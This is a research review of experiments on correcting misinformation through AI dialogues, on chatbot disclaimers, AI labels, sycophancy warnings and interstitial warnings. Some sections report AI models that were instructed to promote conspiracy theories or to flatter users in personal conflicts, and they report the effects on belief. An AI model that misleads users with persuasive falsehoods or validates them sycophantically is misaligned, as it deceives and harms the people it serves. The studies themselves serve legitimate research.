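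A bare "FALSE" on an obscure claim is probably close to a worst case. Nibat and colleagues found that both of their labels still outweighed the effect of repetition after three days. Ecker and colleagues cite several studies in which people were more likely to remember a correction if it came with an explanation. An assistant can easily add an explanation and can fit it to the reasons a user gives.

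### Dialogues with people who believe in conspiracies

Conspiracy theories are a hard test for corrections, because believers often know a lot about their theory and may see it as part of who they are. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The AI then tried to persuade most of them that their theory was wrong, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

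Confidence fell more in the treatment group than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. In both experiments, the treatment group's average confidence dropped by about a fifth. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who had discussed their theory ended up thinking it more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group.

The effect also lasted. In the first experiment, participants' confidence in the theory did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and follow-ups ten days and two months later. The result holds even if we assume that the 14% who did not reply went back to their original beliefs. The effect lasted when Ecker's corrections faded, perhaps partly because participants spent several minutes on evidence about something they cared about. But the follow-up questions repeated the theory, which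 may have reminded people of the conversation, so it is not certain that the effect lasts in everyday reasoning.

Confidence can fall on average even if it rises for some people, so the researchers also looked for groups in which the dialogue might have backfired. People who considered their theory extremely important to their worldview still lost 5.8 points of confidence relative to the control group, about a third to a half of the overall effect. A statistical model that combined many personal characteristics predicted a drop in every group it identified, including people with very little trust in AI. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that dialogues also reduced belief in theories with deep religious and ethnic roots.

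### Why the dialogues work

The AI might have succeeded because of its evidence, its friendly manner, its apparent neutrality or the length of its replies. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people.

| Version of the conversation | Model | Average fall in confidence, in points |
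|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | GPT-4 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
| AI told to be as brief as possible | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | GPT-4 | 11.9 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
| Standard dialogue | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
| A single message answering the person's reasons | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
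| Conversation about something else | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without it, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. A single message with evidence kept about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue, and short replies worked at least as well as long ones. The comparisons between the GPT-4 versions could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so a friendly manner or an appearance of neutrality might still add a little to the effect.

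People's confidence in their beliefs fell slightly on average even in the version without evidence, where one might expect a defensive reaction because the AI contradicted them without giving them a good reason to change their minds. Neither presenting the conversation as a debate nor announcing that the AI would try to persuade them made people hold their beliefs more strongly.

Evidence may help even when little of it exists. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested AI dialogues about conspiracy theories on events that had just happened, including the first attempt to assassinate Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The dialogues reduced belief in these theories, although the AI had no large body of debunking to draw on. People who had discussed the first attempt were also less receptive to conspiracy theories about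 the second attempt to assassinate Trump.

### The same method can spread false beliefs

If people respond to facts they cannot check during a conversation, invented facts might persuade them too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told an AI to argue for or against the theory, using versions of GPT-4o in three of the four experiments.

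| Version of GPT-4o | Change when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 points |
| Ordinary version | −12.9 points | +11.9 points |
| Ordinary version, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 points | +4.6 points |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Adding the instruction cut the promoting effect by roughly two thirds and hardly changed the debunking effect. GPT-4o could still mislead people by choosing accurate but suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the fourth experiment, three newer models also promoted theories effectively when told to. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

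False beliefs acquired this way were not especially hard to correct. In the experiment with safeguards removed, the AI rebutted its earlier false claims in another conversation, which lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about six points below its starting level. This correction came immediately, before the new belief had time to become established.

These results make error, rather than backfire, the main risk of correcting users. An assistant that wrongly contradicts a user may well persuade them, because they can't easily tell mistaken evidence from accurate evidence. According to the Science Media Centre, a fact-check of a sample of the AI's arguments in the 2024 dialogues found 99% of them true. But those dialogues were mainly about famous, often-debunked theories. An assistant is likely to make more mistakes on obscure questions, where the user may know more than the model.

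### Correcting a belief without teaching a skill

A correction can change a user's mind about a false claim without making them better at spotting the next one. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. At each session, participants judged whether pictures with news headlines were real or fake and discussed them with GPT-4o, which had access to a web search. The model tried to change their minds when they were wrong and agreed with them when they were right. Participants then judged new items on their own.

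Talking to the AI improved people's accuracy by 21% on average. But when they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they got worse at recognising fakes. Rani and colleagues suspect that people came to rely on the AI instead of learning how to judge the news themselves.

The decline is weaker evidence than the improvement. Every participant used the AI, so there was no comparison group to show whether performance would have dropped anyway, perhaps because people got bored or later items were harder. Each session's test also had only four new items, so one more mistake lowered a person's score by 25 percentage points. The study does show that correcting people's mistakes about particular stories did not make them better at judging other stories. The conditions also favoured the AI, because the researchers had removed the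 items it misjudged.

This finding is consistent with the spillover from conspiracy dialogues if people learn different things from the two kinds of dialogue. An argument against one conspiracy theory may make people doubt similar theories, since many have the same weaknesses, such as needing thousands of people to keep a secret. Learning that one news photograph is fake helps people much less in judging the next one.

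### What this means for an assistant that contradicts its user

An assistant has little reason to avoid correcting a user for fear of backfire. Worldview backfire is rare, and the best remaining evidence for it comes from short labels on a president's tweets. Familiarity backfire did not appear in most careful tests, so an assistant can repeat a myth once to make clear what it is correcting. Repeating it again has no obvious benefit and may make the myth more familiar.

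The experiments also suggest that a correction should give a clear verdict where the evidence allows one, since "disputed" had less effect than "false", and should answer the user's own reasons with specific evidence. One message is usually enough. If it doesn't persuade the user, further argument will probably add little, so the assistant can leave the matter there.

A developer may still have a commercial reason to avoid corrections. In the experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, people rated the AI that argued for their theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and thought its arguments were stronger. Ratings like these could reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

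Correction could also drive away the people who most need it. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of people left during or after the standard dialogue without giving a final rating, compared with 0.8% of those who got a single message and 2.4% of those who discussed something else. The 18 people who left the standard dialogue could not have changed the result much. Even if all of them had become completely certain of their theory, the average fall in confidence would have shrunk by less than two points. But these participants were paid to finish, whereas someone using an assistant at home can close the window at the first sign of disagreement or switch to a chatbot that agrees with them.

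People in these experiments had also agreed to discuss their beliefs. A user who only asked for help with a speech has not agreed to that, and may react differently to a correction. No one has tested what happens when an assistant corrects the same person many times over months or years. The user might trust it more after finding that its corrections were right, or might stop mentioning subjects where it disagrees. A developer could find out by randomly varying how readily an assistant corrects its users, then measuring months later what they believe, what they still ask about and how many have stopped using it.

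## General warnings and the standing disclaimer under a chatbot

The standing disclaimer under a chatbot's text box is a general warning about every answer, unlike a correction, which disputes one particular claim by the user. General warnings have had small effects on social media, and some made people doubt true news as well as false. In one experiment with chatbots, a disclaimer helped people spot errors without making them doubt correct answers, but in others disclaimers changed little or helped with only one kind of task.

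### General warnings about false news

In the experiment on "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags, Clayton and colleagues also showed about half the participants a general warning before they saw any headlines. It resembled the tips for spotting false news that Facebook had put at the top of users' feeds a month earlier. Among people who saw no tags, the warning lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point accuracy scale, a third as much as a "Disputed" tag did. It also lowered ratings of true headlines by 0.12 points, so people became more suspicious of headlines in general but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

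This loss of belief in true headlines disappeared when some false headlines had "Rated false" tags. Perhaps the tags gave people something specific to be suspicious of. The general warning did not make the tags more effective.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested a wider range of measures on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Most participants saw two Facebook posts that contained fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. The researchers tested a standard version of each measure and a redesigned one meant to cause less distrust. Everyone then rated three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale. The table gives the changes in the United States, relative to a control group.

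| What people saw | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that stressed who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-checks that stressed the claim itself (redesigned) | −0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news (redesigned) | No clear change | −0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
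| The same, noting that misinformation is not widespread (redesigned) | −0.27 | −0.13 |

Four of the six measures in the United States, and four in Poland, made people more sceptical of true claims. None had a clear effect in Hong Kong. Only the fact-checks made Americans better at telling true claims from false ones, and ordinary news coverage of misinformation made Poles worse at it. Hoes and colleagues argue that even a little extra scepticism can do more harm than good, because most people see far more reliable news than misinformation.

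The tips for spotting fake news are the closest of these measures to a general warning. They did not clearly reduce belief in true claims in any of the three countries, nor did they clearly improve discernment. Any effects the posts had on Americans' beliefs were gone a week later. In *Author Correction*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) later added funding from Meta to their declaration of competing interests, having previously mentioned it only in the acknowledgements.

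The design of these studies may exaggerate the problem. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, a study with many false items can itself make people more sceptical. That might apply to the experiment by Clayton's group, where six of the nine headlines were false. It is less of a concern for Hoes and colleagues, who asked about more true claims than false ones.

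### Labels that name AI as the author

Another kind of notice tells readers that AI wrote a text, without judging its accuracy. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, nearly 2,000 Americans rated 16 headlines for accuracy or said how willing they would be to share them. Half of the headlines were false, and half were written by ChatGPT. An "AI-generated" label lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a "False" label. The "AI-generated" label lowered ratings whether a headline was true or false, and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it.

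The second experiment tested why by giving some participants an explanation of what the label meant. The label lowered ratings when people learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, but not when they learned that it had only polished the text or produced a first draft. It also lowered ratings when people got no explanation, so they had apparently assumed that AI did everything. That assumption is usually correct for a chatbot's answer, and the person who asked already knows this.

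Such labels seem to matter even less when a text gives reasons for its claims. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a short argument about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the arguments moved support for the policy by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so any real effect is small. The label also didn't change ratings of accuracy or willingness to share.

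Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so few could have overlooked it. But the label called the model an "expert", which may have offset some distrust. Hedrih (2026), covering the *PNAS Nexus* study in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, noted that the arguments may also have been unusually resistant to distrust because they relied on facts and logic. A headline offers no argument, so readers have less to go on besides its source.

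Earlier research was mixed. The 2024 review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, people who learned that AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. Several experiments on chatbot warnings have since found the same difference between what people think of an AI system and what they do with its answers.

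### Disclaimers on chatbot answers

The most encouraging result comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), in which Nahar, Seo and colleagues showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were correct, six contained minor hallucinations and six contained major ones, which the researchers had prompted the model to invent. In one case, the minor version changed "white" to a pale violet hue, while the major version changed it to neon green and added that space agencies had kept this secret. With every answer, about half of the participants saw a warning, adapted from ChatGPT's notice at the time, that the responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The table gives average accuracy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

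| Answer | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in both kinds of hallucination and left belief in correct answers unchanged. With the warning, people recognised 32% of minor hallucinations and 57% of major ones as inaccurate, compared with 25% and 48% without it.

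The notice improved discernment even though it was the same on every answer, probably because it got people to use what they already knew. Someone who is only half paying attention may miss the neon green, and a reminder that the answer could be wrong may be enough to make them stop and think.

But this experiment tested the warning under favourable conditions. Two thirds of the answers were wrong, and participants had to rate the accuracy of each one, which few people do when they use a chatbot. The benefit would also be smaller with a more accurate assistant. On average, the warning helped people recognise about eight more hallucinations in every 100. If an assistant made errors in 5% of its answers, the warning would help people spot about four more errors in every 1,000 answers. People who saw the warning also clicked "dislike" on hallucinations more often, but they were no less likely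 to click "like" or "share".

### A disclaimer compared with two alternatives

Rating an answer is different from deciding whether to act on it, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) measured what people did with advice. Its 400 American participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers supplied good and bad advice about equally often and paid a small bonus for correct answers.

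One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a sentence reminding them to verify it and adapt it to their problem. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw advice that contained the reasoning but left them to work out the answer.

Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice disagreed with a person's first answer, and calculated

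$$\text{appropriate reliance ratio} = \frac{\text{share of good advice followed}}{\text{share of bad advice followed}}$$

A ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice equally often. For the LSAT questions, following advice meant switching to the suggested answer. For the jars, people could move part of the way toward the suggested number, so the researchers used three definitions of following advice. Each cell of the table gives the share of good advice that people followed, then the share of bad advice they followed.

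| Form of advice | LSAT | Jars: any move toward the advice | Jars: more than halfway | Jars: nearly all the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% / 56% | 91% / 85% | 80% / 61% | 47% / 32% |
| Disclaimer | 71% / 44% | 91% / 78% | 74% / 53% | 39% / 21% |
| Highlighting | 52% / 38% | 93% / 77% | 80% / 58% | 30% / 23% |
| Implicit answer | 58% / 37% | 67% / 57% | 45% / 45% | 34% / 33% |

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62. It was the only one of the three measures that clearly improved the ratio, and it did so only on this task. Highlighting and implicit answers also made people follow bad LSAT advice less often, but people seemed to follow good advice less often as well, although that second drop could be due to chance.

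On the jars, none of the measures clearly improved the ratio. The disclaimer did reduce how often people almost completely adopted bad advice, from 32% to 21%. Highlighting made people less willing to adopt good advice completely. When the answer was implicit, people were much less likely to move toward good advice at all, perhaps because they thought working out the number wasn't worth the effort.

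The disclaimer's success on the LSAT questions is weaker evidence than it looks. The difference in the ratio had a *p*-value of 0.04. Bo and colleagues compared three measures with plain advice on two tasks, and even if none of the measures worked, six independent comparisons would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one result that strong. None of the measures clearly improved people's final answers, either. Across all groups, people got 46% of the LSAT questions right after reading the advice. They would have got 62% right if they had always chosen the correct answer when either they or GPT-4o had it.

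The disclaimer had one other advantage on the LSAT questions. People who followed bad advice with a disclaimer gained less confidence in their answers than people who followed good advice with one, as they should. The other groups showed no such difference. The disclaimer also took little extra time to read, while highlighting slowed people down and made them think the advice was less accurate and less helpful.

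### Disclaimers on medical and financial advice

A standing disclaimer matters most where a mistake could do serious harm, but the evidence there is discouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to chatbot errors, including a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far students followed its advice. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They think telling people where a system tends to fail is more promising. In an experiment on three kinds of task, such descriptions helped people find the AI's errors and rely on it more appropriately.

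*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that disclaimers can backfire because some people take them as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. This exploratory study had only 52 participants, mostly men and mostly highly educated, who gave 378 ratings of short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer's position made no statistically clear difference to how much people said it had influenced them.

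That question was a poor measure of influence. People who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the averages of 3.23 to 3.40 among those who had seen one. The claim that disclaimers increase trust rests on open-ended comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. Some people may well react this way, but the study can't show how many do.

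### Warnings that a chatbot may flatter its user

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without stating anything false, for instance by assuring them they were right in a quarrel. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot trusted it more, thought its answers were better and were less willing to make up with the other person than those who used a less agreeable one. In other work, talking to sycophantic AI left people less satisfied with their real social interactions. People still tend to prefer sycophantic systems, so they have little reason to switch.

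Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a warning would help. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Three of the four groups saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

- The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI and not human.
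- The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The third also said that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives differences from the group without a banner, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically clear difference.

| Outcome | AI notice | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's moral qualities | No clear change | −0.18* | −0.16* |
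| Perceived objectivity | No clear change | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear change | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The AI notice had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two sycophancy warnings made people think less of the chatbot, but barely changed how sure they were that they had been in the right and did not make them more inclined to apologise.

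The warnings' effects on opinion and influence differ less than the paper's title suggests. The two sycophancy warnings lowered people's belief that they had been in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as they lowered perceived objectivity. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the confidence intervals for both estimates extend to about 0.2, so a modest benefit is still possible. The result for apologies and other repairs is firmer, at least for the strongest warning, whose confidence interval excludes a benefit of 0.15.

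Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations. A warning may change people's considered opinion of a chatbot without changing how the chatbot makes them feel, and people who saw the warnings felt just as understood and cared for as those who didn't. People may also accept that flattery sways people in general but not believe it sways them, or they may feel that knowing about the flattery protects them from it. The researchers suggest changing the model instead, for example by having it present other perspectives or ask questions before it takes the user's side.

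### Why the results differ

People can act on a warning only if they have some way to check the answer. Nahar and colleagues used general questions, and many people know enough to doubt an answer about neon green. An LSAT question contains everything needed to solve it, so a suspicious reader can go back and look for the flaw. The jar photographs hid many of the beans, so someone who doubted the advice had little to go on except their own guess. In the conversations about conflicts, the chatbot had heard only the user's side, and nobody was there to give the other. Nahar and colleagues suspect that their warning worked partly because their participants were better than average at telling truth from falsehood, since motivation does not help people who lack the ability.

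This explanation doesn't fit the medical students as well, since they presumably had some relevant knowledge. But their trial used ChatGPT's standard notice, which many of them may have seen often enough to ignore. The disclaimer in the LSAT experiment was a new first-person sentence at the end of the advice, and it included an instruction.

Results also depend on what researchers measure. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it, and note that most studies measure only reliance. A warning can make people more sceptical without making them check answers or rely on them less. They cite an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims generated by AI. The sycophancy warnings produced much the same pattern.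 A survey that measures only trust in a chatbot could therefore make a disclaimer look more protective than it is.

### Seeing the same warning every day

Someone who uses a chatbot daily may see its disclaimer thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may develop alarm fatigue, learning to ignore a warning that seldom turns out to matter, and suggest that a fixed disclaimer may work best with new or occasional users. This is plausible, but no experiment seems to have varied how often people see a chatbot's disclaimer and measured whether it stops working.

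The available evidence is indirect. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues saw the same warning 18 times in about 15 minutes, and it still had an effect on average, but this is weak evidence about months of use. The effects that Hoes and colleagues found had disappeared after a week, which would be a reason to repeat a warning, but showing it too often could cause alarm fatigue. Showing it only when an error is likely would avoid both problems, but it would then no longer be a standing disclaimer.

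*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 116 people at a German university who regularly used both ChatGPT and the university's own chatbot. ChatGPT had a disclaimer under its text box, while the university's chatbot showed a warning only on the login page. Respondents reported noticing fewer hallucinations in the university's chatbot. ChatGPT's permanent disclaimer may have kept people alert, but a survey can't establish that it did. The university's logo may also have made people less critical, and its chatbot may have made fewer mistakes.

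People do not seem to learn when to doubt an assistant just from using it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that gave only correct advice, only wrong advice or a mixture. When participants found out the right answer after each conversation, they later trusted the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

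Jones and colleagues did not test disclaimers, but their results suggest why a disclaimer might become less effective. People who rarely discover an assistant's mistakes will see little evidence that the warning is true, so they may conclude that it is a formality, even if the assistant has misled them many times.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have concentrated on telling people that they are talking to a machine. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires AI-generated content to be identifiable. The act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties.

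In the United States, the main laws concern companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. The company must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companion chatbots to tell all users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. New York's Senate Bill S9051B, from the 2025–2026 session, prohibits AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

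The notices these laws require are close to the plain AI banner that had no detectable effect in the sycophancy experiment. They can still prevent people from mistaking a machine for a person. When Gallegos and colleagues left their AI-written arguments unlabelled, 39% of readers thought a human had written them. The labels corrected that mistake for nearly everyone but did not make the arguments less persuasive.

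Blanchard and colleagues think that a disclaimer gives limited protection to a company that hopes to rely on it in court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers who submitted citations invented by AI tools, on the grounds that the lawyers were responsible for checking them.

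## Interstitials, information panels and source links

People can ignore a disclaimer under a text box without realizing it. An interstitial is harder to ignore because readers have to dismiss it, and in experiments such interruptions have strongly affected what people do next. Information panels and source links give readers something to check the content against, but they depend on readers opening them, and most don't.

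### Lessons from browser warnings

Web browsers had to choose between full-page warnings and less intrusive notices before social media platforms did. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2020) cites a phishing experiment in which 79% of people turned back at a full-page warning, while only 13% heeded a notice that did not interrupt them. All major browsers now use full-page warnings. A study of more than 25 million browser warnings found that they protected people from malware and phishing sites about 75% to 90% of the time.

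Kaiser and colleagues tested whether disinformation warnings would follow the same pattern. They asked 40 students to look up four facts on Google and suggested two websites for each. In two of the four searches, the first website carried a warning. Half the students saw a contextual notice, a line of text with a red icon beside the search result. The other half saw an interstitial modelled on Google Chrome's malware page. Each student saw the warning twice, for a total of 40 encounters per design.

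| | Contextual notice | Interstitial |
|---|---|---|
| Went on to the flagged site | 33 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Visited another source | 11 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

Many students had missed the contextual notice. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the 20 who had seen it did not know that it was a disinformation warning. Everyone noticed the interstitial, but only 12 of 20 understood what it was about. Seven others thought it warned of a virus or some other danger and quickly went back without reading the text.

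In a second study, 238 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk used a simulated search engine and earned a bonus for finding the right answers. In some searches, an interstitial warning appeared the first time they clicked a useful result. They went on to another source in 86% of those searches, compared with 19% of searches without a warning.

### Did the message matter?

This second study also compared eight versions of the interstitial. Some explained that the site contained false or misleading information, and the bluntest read only "WARNING: This website is dangerous". Kaiser and colleagues scored how well people understood each version on a scale from −2 to 2, then compared the clearest with the least clear.

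| Participants | Version | Understanding | Went to another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Clearest | 1.41 | 87% |
| Liberals | "This website is dangerous" | −1.94 | 85% |
| Conservatives | Clearest | 0.88 | 76% |
| Conservatives | "This website is dangerous" | −1.91 | 83% |

People who had completely misunderstood the warning changed course about as often as people who had understood it. How much a version frightened people also made no detectable difference. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that friction caused most of the effect, because going back was easier than reading the warning and deciding whether to believe it.

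Kaiser and colleagues did not test that idea directly, and the comparisons were small. Liberals saw their clearest version in only 39 searches and conservatives saw theirs in 25, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The researchers also mention that vague warnings might work by frightening people and clear ones by informing them, which would produce similar totals for different reasons. A screen with a "Continue" button and no message would show how much effect the interruption has by itself.

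These participants could also turn back easily because the results page, unlike a chatbot, linked to other articles with the same answer. The study recorded which pages people visited but did not measure what they believed.

### Covered posts and prompts before sharing

Facebook reported that people who saw its COVID-19 warnings did not go on to view the content 95% of the time. That looks even better than these results, but Facebook gave no figure for similar posts without a cover. People who scrolled past counted as not viewing the post, and many of them would have done so anyway. Twitter's covered election tweets are also hard to interpret, because Twitter restricted the sharing of those tweets at the same time.

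People may also learn less from a cover than from a correction that comes later. Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw "true" or "false" tags before, during or after reading a headline. A week later, those who had seen the tags after reading judged the headlines most accurately. The experiment tested tags rather than full covers, but the result suggests that advance warnings are better at keeping people away from a claim than at helping them remember it was false.

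Platforms can also interrupt people with a prompt just before they share something. In 20 experiments with 26,863 people, summarised by Johansson and colleagues, prompts to think about accuracy reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 10% relative to a control group. If 30 people in 100 would otherwise share a false headline, about 27 still would. Fact-checkers' labels produced more than twice that reduction in Martel and Rand's pooled experiments. However, prompts can appear on every post because nobody has to find out first whether the post is false. Other researchers have contested the result for prompts, and little is known about whether prompts still work after people have seen them many times.

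Twitter tried a more concrete prompt, which asked users whether they wanted to read an article before reposting it. The company reported that people who saw the prompt opened articles 40% more often. This increase in reading does not necessarily mean they made better decisions about what to share. WhatsApp adds friction without showing any message about accuracy. By late 2022, users could forward a message to at most five groups at a time, or to one group if it had already been forwarded at least five times.

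### Panels, and what people find when they search

An information panel takes more effort to use than a prompt, because readers have to take in other material and compare it with the post. Kaiser and colleagues cite a study by Bode and Vraga of related links shown next to misinformation. When the links debunked the claim, people who had believed it moved somewhat toward the accurate view. This limited effect depended on the links addressing the claim itself. If a panel covers only the general topic, readers have to work out for themselves how it applies to the claim.

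Readers who do look further may end up worse informed. Media literacy courses commonly teach people to search online when they doubt a story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments and found that searching could increase belief in false stories. According to Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, searching raised the probability of rating a false or misleading article as true by 18% to 22%, and people with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

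Searching does not always have this effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching online. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and their ratings of the speakers' credibility also fell. Part of the drop may have come from having time to think, since the study compared the same people's earlier and later ratings.

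The two results are compatible if searching helps only when good information is easy to find. By the time people searched for well-known COVID-19 myths, many reliable pages had addressed them. A new or obscure false story may have no rebuttal yet, and a search for its distinctive words will mostly turn up pages that repeat it. Telling users to "verify important information" is therefore better advice for some questions than for others. If the assistant linked to a page that addresses the claim, users would at least not have to rely on poor search results.

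### The same AI answer in six forms

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) is the largest test of adding links and other features to AI answers. In March and April 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search summaries to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Everyone read the same text, but each of six groups saw it presented differently.

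One group saw the plain text and learned that AI had written it. The second saw it as an ordinary search result and learned that AI had not written it. The other four knew it came from AI and saw one addition each:

- clickable links to sources
- green and orange highlighting
- a line giving the percentage of users who had found such answers helpful
- an introductory explanation of how AI search works, with its benefits and limits

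Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was. Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a measure of trust. The table gives differences from the plain AI answer, and an asterisk marks a statistically clear difference.

| Presentation | Trust | Willingness to share | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14* | −2.5 seconds* |
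| Links to sources | +0.09* | +0.12* | +5.9 seconds* |
| Highlighting | −0.16* | −0.18* | −5.1 seconds* |
| Other users' ratings | +0.02 | +0.02 | −1.7 seconds |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 | −1.3 seconds |

All these effects on trust are small on a seven-point scale. People trusted ordinary search results slightly more, but the difference was no longer significant under a stricter statistical test. The evidence that people distrusted the text because AI had written it therefore comes mainly from their reluctance to share it.

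Links raised trust whether or not they worked. For seven of the questions, Li and Aral made a second version of the answer in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Each participant in the links group saw three of these answers. Participants trusted them only 0.02 points less than answers with valid links, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Aral found no sign that people noticed a bad link, even in the first answer they saw, on which they spent the most time.

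Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are invalid, but they replaced only one link per answer with an invalid one. Answers whose links were all invalid might have been trusted less. Their margin of error is also wide enough that one invalid link could cancel about half of the trust that links add.

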